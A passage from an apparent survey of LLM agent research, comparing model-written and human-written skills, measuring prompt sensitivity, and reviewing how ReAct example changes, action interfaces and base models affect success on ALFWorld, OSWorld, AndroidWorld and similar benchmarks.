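1. It runs the agent with the current skill and reads the record to find out what went wrong.
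2. It writes one or two revised versions, each with a reason for the change.
3. It runs the agent again with each version and gets the scores.
4. A separate session, which cannot see the writer's reasoning, rejects versions that change nothing of substance or that the agent never opens.
5. The writer picks a version to continue from, or stops.

The model could write up to four versions of each skill. With these skills, the agent solved 60.7% of the tasks, compared with 56.4% with the human-curated skills. That lead depended on a further step, in which the model improved its own instructions for revising skills. Without that step the agent solved 55.9%, and with a rival method that revises each skill over two rounds it solved 54.5%. The differences amount to a few tasks out of 83, so model-written skills were roughly as good as curated ones here, and perhaps slightly better.

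This fits ExpeL, where GPT-4's insights helped only after practice attempts. It may also partly explain the contrast with AppAgent, whose agent never tested whether its notes improved its results.

In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a model build a "playbook", a list of short entries with counters for how often each one helped or harmed, much like ExpeL's list of insights. A model that revises its notes needs to know how each attempt turned out. On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, the playbook raised an average of two completion measures from 42.4% to 59.4% with DeepSeek-V3.1. Filling the context with worked examples raised it only to 46.0%. The paper did not test a playbook written by people.

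On AppWorld the agent sees whether its code ran, and the playbook worked nearly as well when the note-writing model did not have the correct answers. Labelling terms in financial documents provides no such signal, and accuracy on that task fell from 70.7% to 67.3% when the model updated its playbook during the test without seeing the answers.

Zhang and colleagues also show why the notes should be kept as separate entries. In one trial, a model rewrote all of its notes after each task. At one step it condensed them from 18,282 tokens to 122, and accuracy dropped from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had reached without notes. A model that keeps its own notes therefore needs a scaffold that stops it from discarding them.

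### Workflows for websites

*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) offers an early comparison with hand-written material for agents that operate websites. Its GPT-4 agent worked through the 812 WebArena tasks in sequence. After each task, another model judged whether the attempt had succeeded. If so, the agent wrote down the reusable part as a workflow, replacing details with placeholders, so "dry cat food" became a slot for any product name. Workflows could build on earlier ones. For example, a workflow for finding a place by its name later became the start of one for finding its zip code.

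The agent completed 35.5% of the tasks. SteP, an earlier agent with 14 workflows that experts had written for this benchmark, had completed 33.0%. The overall figures hide large differences between the sites:

| | SteP (workflows by people) | Agent Workflow Memory (workflows by the model) |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 37.0% | 30.8% |
| Forum | 59.0% | 50.9% |
| Software projects | 32.0% | 31.8% |
| Shop administration | 24.0% | 29.1% |
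| Maps | 30.0% | 43.3% |

The two agents differ in more than their workflows, so the table does not isolate the effect of who wrote the workflows. Without workflows, the Wang team's agent completed 15.0% of the tasks, so the workflows its model wrote more than doubled its score. Part of that gain comes from repetition, since WebArena generates many of its tasks from the same templates. On a smaller set with only one task per template, the agent completed 33.2% with workflows and 20.5% without them, while SteP completed 32.1%.

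### Recordings in place of manuals

In recent work on GUI agents, people mostly demonstrate tasks and a model writes the instructions. For *Work2Skill*, people carried out 350 desktop tasks while a program recorded the screen, their clicks and keystrokes, and the names of the interface elements they used, where the application provided them. A model then used each recording to write a skill containing the steps, their required order and the final checks, replacing details such as a particular date with general descriptions.

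The recordings total about eight and a half hours, or less than two minutes per task, not counting the time to set them up and check them. Recording a task takes no skill in writing prompts, so someone who knows the company's reimbursement portal can do it. OpenAI and Anthropic now offer similar recording features.

The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved completely on MyPCBench, a set of everyday office and personal tasks on a desktop. The variants change details of the original tasks, such as a flight's destination and date, and the models reused the skills from the originals.

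| | Original tasks, no skill | Original tasks, with skill | Variants, no skill | Variants, with skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.4% | 48.4% | 37.5% | 46.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 42.2% | 50.0% | 45.3% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 9.4% | 20.3% | 12.5% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.3% | 12.5% | 6.3% | 12.5% |

The variants are the fairer test because, on the original tasks, the skill describes a successful solution to the same task. Each set has only 64 tasks, so a nine-point gain is about six more tasks, but every model gained on both sets.

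*Work2Skill* does not include a version with human-written text. Exploration without a person also continues in *Improving Proficiency and Efficiency of Android GUI Agents via Self-Generating Tool Actions* (2026), where an agent inspects an app's main screen, attempts a series of practice tasks and turns the results into a guide. The guide is limited to eight verified skills to keep the model from padding it with invented ones. Of the experiments described here, only AppAgent's compares human-written with model-written notes on real screens within a single system, and it is three years old. Li and colleagues warn that results from terminal tasks may not carry over to GUI agents.

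### Does a stronger model need the notes less?

In *SkillsBench*, the benefit of curated skills did not shrink consistently as models improved. The weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, gained least, at 4.1 points, and seems to have been unable to use the advice. GLM 5.1, a mid-range model, gained most, at 25.7 points. GPT-5.5 scored highest without skills and still gained 15.8 points in the same scaffold, while Claude Opus 4.8 gained 8.4.

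Stronger models gain more, and the pattern is clearer when models write their own notes, since a weak model has to produce the advice as well as follow it. In the playbook experiments, DeepSeek-V3.1 gained 7.6 points on the financial labelling task when it practised with the correct answers, while the weaker Llama-3.3-70B gained 2.4. On AppWorld, DeepSeek-V3.1 gained 17.0 points and GPT-OSS-120B gained 5.9. Using a different model to diagnose the attempts made little difference. When GPT-OSS-120B did this and DeepSeek-V3.1 did everything else, the gain on the labelling task was still 5.9 points.

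*Work2Skill* separates the author from the user more completely. The table gives average scores out of 100 on the original MyPCBench tasks, with partial credit.

| Who wrote the skill | GPT-5.5 does the task | Qwen3.5-9B does the task |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 74.7 | 24.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 75.8 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.3 | 36.7 |

GPT-5.5 and the small model wrote their skills with access to the same human recordings. GPT-5.5 gained more than ten points from its own skills but almost nothing from the small model's. The small model gained from either set, but even with GPT-5.5's skills in its context, it scored less than half of what GPT-5.5 had scored without any skills.

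## How much do wording and examples change the result?

Two people would word the same rules, notes and examples for an agent differently. Instruction sensitivity is how much an agent's success on the same task changes when its prompt is reworded or its examples are swapped. Wang and colleagues named it among the weaknesses of prompted agents.

### Counting the tasks that flip

Comparing a benchmark's success rates under two prompts can miss nearly all of the effect of changing the prompt. Suppose an agent solves tasks 1 to 50 out of 100 with one prompt and tasks 51 to 100 with the other. It scores 50% both times, although the outcome of every task has changed.

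Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, therefore compare prompts task by task. For one task and a set *P* of prompts that all ask for the same thing, they compute

*S* = Σ |*Y*(*p_i*) − *Y*(*p_j*)| / C(|*P*|, 2)

*Y*(*p*) is 1 if the model succeeds with prompt *p* and 0 if it fails. The sum runs over all pairs of prompts, and C(|*P*|, 2) is the number of pairs. The PromptSensiScore (PSS) is the average over all *N* tasks:

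PSS = (1/*N*) Σ *S_i*

PSS is thus the chance that two different prompts, picked at random, lead to different outcomes on the same task. In the example above it is 1. With 12 prompts there are 66 pairs, so a task that 11 prompts solve has a PSS of 11/66, or 0.17, and one that only six solve has a PSS of 36/66, or 0.55. Zhuo and colleagues generally consider a model robust if its PSS is below 0.1.

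One study tested eight open models with 12 prompts each on four sets of questions about common sense, science, mathematics and programming. Llama 3 70B was the least sensitive to the choice of prompt, but size alone did not explain the differences, since three Qwen1.5 models of very different sizes were about equally sensitive. Worked examples made the models less sensitive, and the first example helped most. Models were also less sensitive where they assigned a high probability to the correct answer.

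Those were single answers, generated with random sampling switched off. An agent's result can change from run to run even with the same prompt. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran a GPT-5 agent ten times on each of a set of OSWorld tasks. It solved about 78% of them at least once but only about 36% all ten times, so roughly four tasks in ten had both successes and failures with the same wording. A PSS computed from single runs would count all of this variation as sensitivity to the prompt. Most studies of agents instead compare success rates, often from one run per prompt, and small differences in those rates mean little.

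### Twelve changes to ReAct's examples

In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) report the most thorough test of this kind on ReAct. They took the original ALFWorld prompts, each with two worked examples of the same type as the task, and changed only the examples. Two GPT-3.5 models played all 134 games. GPT-4 and Claude Opus played 60, ten of each type, to save money.

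Six of the changes are to the thoughts. In the original examples, the agent typically writes a thought just before a command, for instance that it has found a spray bottle and needs to take it next.

- *Thoughts at the start*: one long thought at the beginning of the example replaces the scattered ones. It cannot name the place where the object will turn up, so it says "once I find" the object.
- *General thoughts at the start*: the same, with "the object" and "the desired location" in place of names.
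- *Placebo*: every thought becomes advice to take a deep breath and work step by step.
- *Reordered*: the sentences inside each thought swap places, so the next step comes before the discovery.
- *Failures*: the example contains two invalid commands, and the game answers each with "Nothing happens."
- *Explained failures*: after each invalid command, a thought gives the reason, such as not holding the object.

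The other six concern the games in the examples. Verma and colleagues either replaced the names of objects and places with synonyms, or added futile moves and changed the goal's location, or cut each example to the shortest possible solution. They also tried one example of each of the six task types, one example of the right type and one of another, and two examples of another type.

The table gives the percentage of games won.

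| Examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| Thoughts at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50 |
| General thoughts at the start | 41 | 50.7 | 33.3 | 46.6 |
| Placebo | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Reordered | 28.3 | 42.5 | 30 | 50 |
| Failures | 43.3 | 47 | 50 | 53.3 |
| Explained failures | 41.6 | 44.7 | 36.6 | 30 |
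| Synonyms | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 50 |
| Futile moves, other goal location | 30 | 42.5 | 23.3 | 46.6 |
| Shortest solution | 20.1 | 39.5 | 50 | 43.3 |
| One of each type | 32 | too long | 23.3 | 50 |
| One right type, one other | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60 |
| Both of another type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |

With 60 games, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. Claude Opus's drop from 56.6% to 50% is a difference of four games and could easily be chance. Its drop from 56.6% to 30% and GPT-4's rise from 23.3% to 50% are differences of 16 games each, which is too large to dismiss as chance.

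### Do the thoughts matter?

Verma and colleagues conclude that the position and content of the thoughts have little effect on performance. The evidence on position is fairly good. All three OpenAI models did better with the thoughts gathered at the start, and Claude Opus did only slightly worse. But the result may not carry over to screens. Nothing in ALFWorld changes unless the agent changes it, so a plan made at the first move stays valid. On a phone, a permission request can make the plan invalid by the second tap.

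The claim about content does not fit Claude Opus. Its success rate nearly halved with placebo thoughts and fell just as far when the only thoughts in the examples explained failures. Treating Claude Opus as the exception is odd, because it was the best of the four models with the original prompt.

The journal version, Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, adds the comparison that the preprint lacked, with examples that contain no thoughts at all:

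| ALFWorld games won | Commands only | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.3% | 27.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44% | 50.7% |
| GPT-4 (a later version) | 70.0% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus | 43.3% | 56.6% |

(The baseline for GPT-3.5 Instruct is 50.7% here and 44.7% in the preprint.)

GPT-4's gain with failure examples probably came from dropping the thoughts, and the mistakes in the examples may have taught it nothing. GPT-4 did far better without thoughts, and the failure prompt that Bhambri and colleagues print contains none. They observed that models write thoughts only if the examples do, so a GPT-4 agent with that prompt issued commands without writing thoughts. The later version of GPT-4 won 60% of games with failures in its examples and 70% with neither failures nor thoughts.

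Yao and colleagues had found the reverse with PaLM-540B, where ReAct beat commands alone with all six orderings of the examples. Both findings can be true because they concern different models. Thoughts helped PaLM-540B and probably Claude Opus, badly hurt GPT-4, and made little clear difference to the GPT-3.5 models. The table refutes the idea that ReAct's format is good for language models in general, but it does not show that thoughts are useless.

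The absolute scores are also uncertain. With PaLM-540B, reshuffling the example games alone moved ReAct's score between 48% and 71%. ExpeL reports 40% for ReAct with GPT-3.5 Turbo, against 27.6% here. A ten-point gap between two versions of a prompt is within the range that reshuffling the examples can produce.

### Examples from the wrong task

The study's most important result is the collapse in the last row of the large table, where no model given two examples of another task type won more than 6.6% of its games. Verma and colleagues infer that performance depends on the similarity between example and task, and that the model is retrieving and imitating rather than reasoning.

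There is another explanation for much of the drop. The ReAct prompt opens by telling the model to interact with a household and then goes straight to the examples. It never lists the commands, so the model can learn them only from the examples. The researchers paired the task types arbitrarily:

| Task | Examples shown | Command the examples would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Put an object somewhere | Examine an object under a lamp | put |
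| Clean | Cool | clean |
| Heat | Put | heat |
| Cool | Put two objects | cool |
| Examine under a lamp | Clean | switch on the lamp |
| Put two objects | Heat | none |

In five of the six pairings, the agent had to guess a command it had never seen, in a game that responds to any misspelt or misphrased command with "Nothing happens." A person would do badly too. Claude Opus's other scores fit this explanation. It won 60% of games when one of its two examples was of the right type, and 50% when it had one example of each type.

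Missing commands do not explain every drop in success. GPT-3.5 Instruct fell to 17.9% when only one of its two examples matched the task. In a separate test, Verma and colleagues gave it examples of putting one object somewhere and asked it to put two, which only repeats the same commands. Its success rate fell from 52% to 9%. When they used heating examples for a task of putting an object somewhere, the rate fell from 18% to 0%, although heating tasks end with putting the object down. ExpeL's agent, also on a GPT-3.5 model, lost most of its gain when it saw random past successes instead of similar ones.

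Similarity between the example and the task clearly matters for the GPT-3.5 models. For the stronger models, the study does not separate its effect from the effect of knowing the commands. Listing the commands in the prompt would have separated the two. GUI agents such as AppAgent do list their functions, so they would rely less on a matching example to learn the commands.

The synonym test has a plainer flaw. The researchers meant to make 36 substitutions in the examples, such as "refrigerator" for "fridge" and "cupboard" for "cabinet", while the game kept the old names. But the replacement also changed parts of other words. In the prompt that Bhambri and colleagues print, "open" became "oballpointpen", because it contains "pen", and "potato" became "saucepanato". The examples therefore demonstrate a command that the game does not accept. GPT-3.5 Turbo's fall to 1.6% may reflect the nonsense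 word more than the synonyms. Claude Opus and GPT-3.5 Instruct scored about as well as before, which is rather impressive.

### One extra instruction

The largest effect of wording in the study appears only in an appendix. With the original ReAct prompt, every Claude model scored 0% because the models surrounded their commands with conversational text that the game could not parse. Verma and colleagues added a short instruction to give one action at a time, be concise and always begin with the action, which raised Claude Opus to the 56.6% in the table. The same instruction lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 27.6% to 1%, averaged over six runs.

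GPT-4o scored zero on ALFWorld with every version of the prompt because the parser could not handle its replies, which explained why the last command had failed or justified the next one before giving it. Bhambri and colleagues decided against writing a more tolerant parser, since the other models had not had one. That is fair for comparing models under one set-up, but the zero is not a useful measure of what GPT-4o can do in a household game, because a few lines of code in the scaffold might have changed it.

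On WebShop, six models in the journal version scored only 1% to 8% with ReAct or commands alone, which left little difference to measure. Yao and colleagues had reported 40% for ReAct. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that they sampled different shopping requests, which may no longer have resembled the example. This explanation is hard to believe because ReAct had used one fixed example for all 500 of its requests, so some other difference in the set-up seems more likely. GPT-4 and Claude Opus were tested on only 50 requests, so for them the difference between 4% and 8% is two purchases.

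### Rewording a request to a GUI agent

Recent tests on GUI agents mostly change both the wording of a request and the amount of information in it. They isolate the effect of wording less well than a paraphrase test, but they are closer to the choice a user faces between a short request and a careful one.

*How GUI Agents Fail* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses two instructions for each of 169 tasks in ten phone apps. The concise one states the goal, and the detailed one lists the steps of a route that people had checked. Eleven models attempted every task once with each instruction, with a limit of 15 actions per attempt.

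| Tasks solved | Concise | Detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.9% | 63.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 62.7% | 59.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.7% | 52.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 41.4% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 37.9% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 30.8% | 27.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.8% | 33.7% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 23.7% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.9% | 23.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 15.4% | 10.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 12.4% | 7.1% |

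Step-by-step directions helped four models and hurt six. Averaged over all eleven, they made almost no difference (35.2% with concise prompts, 34.4% with detailed ones). The two models trained specifically on screens, GUI-Owl and UI-TARS, did worse with directions. Only DeepSeek's result changed by much (17 tasks).

GPT-5.6 Sol scored the same with detailed and concise instructions, but it completed 73.9% of the required steps with the detailed ones and 62.6% with the concise ones. It may also have solved different tasks, which can be measured with PSS but not with a success rate. Detailed instructions helped the agents stay on a valid route. Among successful runs, 36.8% strayed at some point with detailed instructions, compared with 46.1% with concise ones.

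*GUI vs. CLI* reports a similar test on desktop software. Rewriting 176 tasks as explicit procedures raised GPT-5.4's success rate only from 59.7% to 60.2%, a difference of one task, but it shortened the average run from 397 seconds to 315.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues got larger gains by clarifying what counts as success. They used OSWorld's checking scripts to rewrite the instructions with explicit criteria, taking care not to give away the solution. They then ran each agent three times on every task.

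| | Average success, original | Average success, clarified | All three runs succeed, original | All three runs succeed, clarified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 68.1% | 45.4% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 73.1% | 61.2% | 67.3% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 55.5% | 35.7% | 38.2% |

For GPT-5, one attempt at the clarified task did better than up to five retries in which it learned only that it had failed (64.5%). Some of the apparent unreliability therefore came from the wording of the request, since an agent can choose a reasonable reading of an ambiguous instruction and still fail if the checker accepts only another. But real users have no checking script to consult, so the clarified scores show what a very precise user could get.

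When the same researchers made cosmetic changes to the desktop, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost two or three points on average, and the share of tasks that Claude solved in all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. These drops are smaller than GPT-5's gain from clearer instructions, but cosmetic changes should not affect the results.

*ElderBench* (2026), a benchmark of phone requests from older adults, found that agents succeed less often when the request is incomplete or indirect. For example, "The sound is too low, I cannot hear it" describes a problem and leaves the agent to find the volume setting. This is a correlation across different tasks, and system settings were among the harder ones anyway, so the phrasing may not be the whole cause.

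### Renaming the actions

Changing the descriptions of the actions can matter far more than rewording the request. In *Harness Tax for GUI Agents*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested models on the same 55 OSWorld tasks with two sets of functions. One set has a single function, `computer_use`, which takes the gesture as an argument and coordinates on a scale from 0 to 999. The other has a separate function for each gesture, such as `click` and `type_text`, and takes coordinates in pixels. The table gives average scores out of 100, with partial credit.

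| | Single function | Separate functions |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 32.7 | 87.7 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 81.6 | 28.9 |

Each interface produces a clear winner between the two models, but the winner changes with the interface. These results come from single runs, but the pattern held when Zhao, Wu and colleagues averaged over 18 matched settings. Switching to separate functions raised Kimi K3's score by 38.5 points and lowered Qwen3.8 Flash Next's by 34.5.

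For example, one task was to insert an audio file into a presentation. With the single function, Qwen3.8 Flash Next inserted and saved the file in 13 decisions. With separate functions, it wrote the horizontal position as `[780]`, a list containing a number, but `click` takes the number itself. The scaffold rejected the call and sent the same request again with no explanation of the error. The run ended after three such calls, before the agent had clicked anything.

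With separate functions, 20 of Qwen's 55 runs ended because of repeated format errors and another 16 ran out of decisions, compared with 2 each with the single function. The format errors are easy to fix, since models recovered from the vast majority of them once the scaffold returned an error message. The runs that ran out of decisions are harder to explain by syntax alone.

Scores also depended on whether the model returned an action as a native function call, a line of Python or JSON text. Kimi K3's score changed by 21 points on average between these formats. For Qwen3.8 Flash Next, switching from native calls to Python lowered the score by 2 points with the single function but raised it by almost 15 with separate functions, so a builder has to choose the functions and the format together.

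These experiments change the coordinate scale as well as the functions and their names. The most likely cause is that each developer trained its model on its own conventions. If so, some of the apparent sensitivity to the prompt is a mismatch between *c_t* and the conventions already learned in θ.

### Are newer models less sensitive?

The best evidence on rewording comes from agents without a GUI. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on GAIA, a set of research questions that need tools, and on τ-bench, a customer-service simulation. GPT-4o rewrote each task five times in the way people type, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments, while keeping all the information. Their measure is

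*R*_prompt = min(accuracy on rewritten tasks / accuracy on original tasks, 1)

A value of 1 means rewording did no harm on average. The measure misses tasks that flipped in opposite directions, so it is less strict than PSS. Even so, sensitivity varied substantially between models, and the newest ones generally showed only modest improvements.

The performance of most of these models changed little when Rabanser and colleagues renamed tool parameters or changed date formats. The changes that produced the swings in *Harness Tax for GUI Agents* were of a different kind. If a parameter changes from `reservation_id` to `reservationId`, a customer-service agent can copy the new name from the tool's description, but a GUI agent that switches from a 0–999 scale to pixels has to express every position it sees in a different unit.

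*Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on reasoning problems in eight forms, including a paraphrase, a shorter version, a longer version and one with the facts in another order. Directly measuring the effect of wording on GUI agents would need similar tests on phone or desktop tasks, with several runs per wording, to separate this effect from the effects of missing information and chance.

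For now, the strongest recent models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.4, look fairly steady when a request changes from brief to detailed, but not all of them are steady when the actions change. Across 126 combinations of functions, reply formats and ways of presenting the history, the middle 80% of average scores ranged from 84 to 94 for GPT-6 Astra, 52 to 88 for Claude Fable 5 and 33 to 91 for Kimi K3, although Kimi K3's best score was the highest of the three. A good score with one prompt is therefore weak evidence of how a 2026 model will do with another builder's prompt, unless the model is one of the steady ones.

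## What shows that reliability depends on the base model?

Replacing an agent's base model while keeping the same prompt can change its score by tens of points, as can renaming its actions. The ReAct, Reflexion and ExpeL papers each include a small test of replacing the model, and later researchers have run larger ones on real interfaces. The AppAgent paper has no such test because it used only GPT-4V.

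### Small models and the founding recipes

Yao and colleagues tested four ways of prompting PaLM on HotpotQA, using versions with 8 billion to 540 billion parameters. The model answered directly, reasoned before answering, issued only search commands, or combined thoughts and commands as in ReAct. With the 8B and 62B versions, ReAct did worst. The researchers then fine-tuned these two models on 3,000 ReAct trajectories that had ended in a correct answer, and did the same for the other three methods. After fine-tuning, ReAct did best. The 8B model fine-tuned with ReAct beat every way of prompting the 62B model, and the 62B model fine-tuned with ReAct beat every way of prompting the 540B model.

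The small models evidently could learn ReAct's format, but not from a handful of examples in *c_t*. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning reasoning and acting together from so few examples. The fine-tuned models were also trained on HotpotQA itself, so this result does not show that they are better agents in general.

Reflexion also failed to help a weak model. On HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, Shinn and colleagues used it to raise GPT-4's score from 80% to 91%, but StarChat Beta, an open programming model, solved 26% with or without it. They concluded that stronger, larger models develop the ability to correct themselves. One weak model is thin evidence for that, and among the stronger models the gain did not grow steadily with strength. The table gives their results for a ReAct agent on 100 HotpotQA questions.

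| Base model | ReAct alone | With Reflexion | Failed questions repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 30% | 55% | 25 of 70 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26% | 38% | 12 of 74 |
| GPT-4 | 39% | 51% | 12 of 61 |

The oldest of the three models, text-davinci-003, gained twice as much as GPT-4 and finished slightly ahead of it. In a second set-up, the models received the relevant passages and only had to reason about them. Text-davinci-003 gained 17 points, GPT-4 gained 12 and the third model gained 14. GPT-4's smaller gains are partly explained by its having fewer failures to repair, but it did not repair a larger share of them than text-davinci-003 did.

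In ExpeL, changing only the model that wrote the insights, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4, raised the HotpotQA score by seven points. Zhao and colleagues observed that GPT-4 followed the rules for adding, editing and voting on insights more closely and made up less.

### Twelve models play ALFWorld

Enough teams have run ReAct on ALFWorld that their scores can be compared, and since 2024 most have run it as a baseline for their own methods. *StateAct* (2024) has the agent keep track of its state, and *ReSpAct* (2024) lets it talk to the user. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) trains a small model and compares it with larger prompted ones. *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) and *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026) propose new ways of planning. The table shows the percentage of games that plain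 ReAct won at the first attempt.

| Base model | Games won | Source |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM-540B | 57 (average prompt), 71 (best prompt) | Yao and colleagues |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) | 78 | Yao and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5, several versions | 28 and 45 | Verma and colleagues |
| | 40 | Zhao and colleagues |
| | 64 | *StateAct* |
| GPT-4 | 23 | Verma and colleagues |
| Claude 3 Opus | 57 | Verma and colleagues |
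| Mixtral 8x22B | 73 | *StateAct* |
| GPT-4o mini | 30 | *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* |
| | 68 | *StateAct* |
| GPT-4o | 66 | *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* |
| | 79 (average prompt) | *ReSpAct* |
| Qwen3-235B | 61 | *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* |
| Gemma 4 26B | 20 | *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* |
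| Qwen3.5-9B | 15 | *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 39 | *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* |

This is not a controlled comparison. Some figures come from the best of six prompts and others from an average or a single prompt. Verma and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Claude Opus on 60 games, ten of each type, while the full set of 134 has between 17 and 31 of each. Zhao and colleagues stopped the agent after 20 moves. A team also has little reason to tune a baseline it hopes to beat. As a result, GPT-4o mini won 30% of games in one paper and 68% in another.

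The best evidence from ALFWorld that the base model matters comes from comparisons within one paper, which are safer than comparisons across papers. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* reports that GPT-4o won 65.7% of games and GPT-4o mini 29.9% with the same ReAct prompt. *SGG-ReflAct* (2026) reports 78.4% and 44.0% for the same two models with a different prompt, NoThinking. With each prompt, the larger model scored about 35 points higher than the smaller one from the same developer.

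A stronger base model does not always make a more reliable agent. GPT-4 did not beat either of the GPT-3.5 models that Verma and colleagues tested. A later version of GPT-4 reached 70% without thoughts in its examples, which suggests that ReAct's format, rather than a lack of ability, had limited GPT-4's score.

GPT-5.4 mini, a 2026 model and the newest entry, won half as many games as GPT-3 did in 2022. It won 23 of 24 games that involve putting one object somewhere and 16 of 23 that involve heating one, but none of the 31 cleaning games, even within five attempts. Cleaning an object differs from heating it mainly in one command and one destination, so a model that can heat an object should be able to clean one. Gemma 4 similarly won 23 of the 24 simplest games but none of the 93 that involve cleaning, heating, cooling or examining. These failures are more likely due to a mismatch in the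 wording of commands than to a lack of ability.

Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 kept sending commands that the game could not recognise, so the graph-based planner paper reports no ReAct scores for them. Verma and colleagues found that commands directly following a thought were invalid 40% of the time for GPT-3.5 Instruct, 80% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 90% for Claude Haiku.

The base model therefore affects the score through its capability and through whether its output happens to match the format that this prompt and parser expect. Only capability improves predictably with newer and larger models.

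### Changing the model inside a GUI agent

In OSWorld's original experiments, Xie and colleagues ran the same baseline agent on real computer interfaces with different base models, giving it a text description of the screen and up to 15 steps per task. It completed 12.2% of the tasks with GPT-4, 6.9% with Qwen-Max, 4.8% with Gemini 1.5 Pro, 3.0% with Mixtral 8x7B and 1.6% with Llama 3 70B. Computer science students who had never used the software completed 72.4%.

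Xie and colleagues were surprised that Claude 3 Opus, which rivalled GPT-4V on common benchmarks, fell far behind it as a desktop agent. Given screenshots as well as text, Claude completed 4.4% of tasks and GPT-4V 12.2%. But on ALFWorld, Claude 3 Opus won more than twice as many games as GPT-4. A model's rank in a text game is evidently a poor guide to how well it will operate a desktop.

Two groups have tested M3A on phones. Rawles and colleagues ran it in 2024, and Xu, Huang and colleagues ran it again with current models in *How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?* (2026), as a baseline for experiments on predicting the next screen.

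| Base model in M3A | Year of test | AndroidWorld tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 2024 | 9.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | 19.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2024 | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2026 | 40.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2026 | 50.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 2026 | 50.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 56.0% |

The weakest model of 2026, small enough to run on a single graphics card, did better than the best model of 2024. Details of M3A's prompts or inputs may have changed between the two years, so comparisons across years are less reliable than comparisons within a year. The two Qwen models give the fairest comparison because they come from one developer and presumably share its conventions for writing actions, which removes much of the mismatch that distorts the ALFWorld table. The larger one's completion rate was about 11 points higher.

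The gain was concentrated in longer tasks. The larger Qwen model scored 62.6% on AndroidWorld's easy tasks and the smaller one 54.6%, while on medium tasks they scored 44.9% and 27.8%. Even GPT-5.4 completed only 29.8% of the hard tasks. The differences among the three stronger models are small. GPT-5.4 completed about six more of the 116 tasks than Gemini 3 Flash, a lead of about five percentage points, and Rawles and colleagues had seen M3A's score change by seven points between runs with different task details.

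Leaderboards that list one score per model show larger gaps but are harder to interpret, because the scores may come from different scaffolds. On AndroidWorld, *HyMobileAgent* (2026) lists 80.2% for Gemini 3.1, 70.7% for GPT-5.4-Pro and 56.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. On the terminal tasks in *SkillsBench*, however, Opus 4.7 did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro, with each model running in its own developer's scaffold. *AndroidDaily* (2026) tests agents on real commercial phone apps, where Gemini 3 Flash completed 62.0% of tasks and the larger Gemini 3 Pro completed 58.6%. Scores can also be lower when someone else runs the same agent. The developer of the phone agent FinalRun reported 97.4% on AndroidWorld, but *AndroidFlux* (2026) reports 71.6% from its own run.

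In *OSUniverse*, Davydova, Jeffries and colleagues (2025) ran the same ReAct agent with several models on 160 desktop tasks, grouped by difficulty. The table gives the number of tasks each model completed in its best run.

| Base model | Read the screen and answer (11) | Short tasks with visible buttons (58) | Longer tasks with scrolling and dialogs (48) | Several subtasks or programs (32) | Open-ended (11) |
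|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10 | 33 | 19 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 11 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

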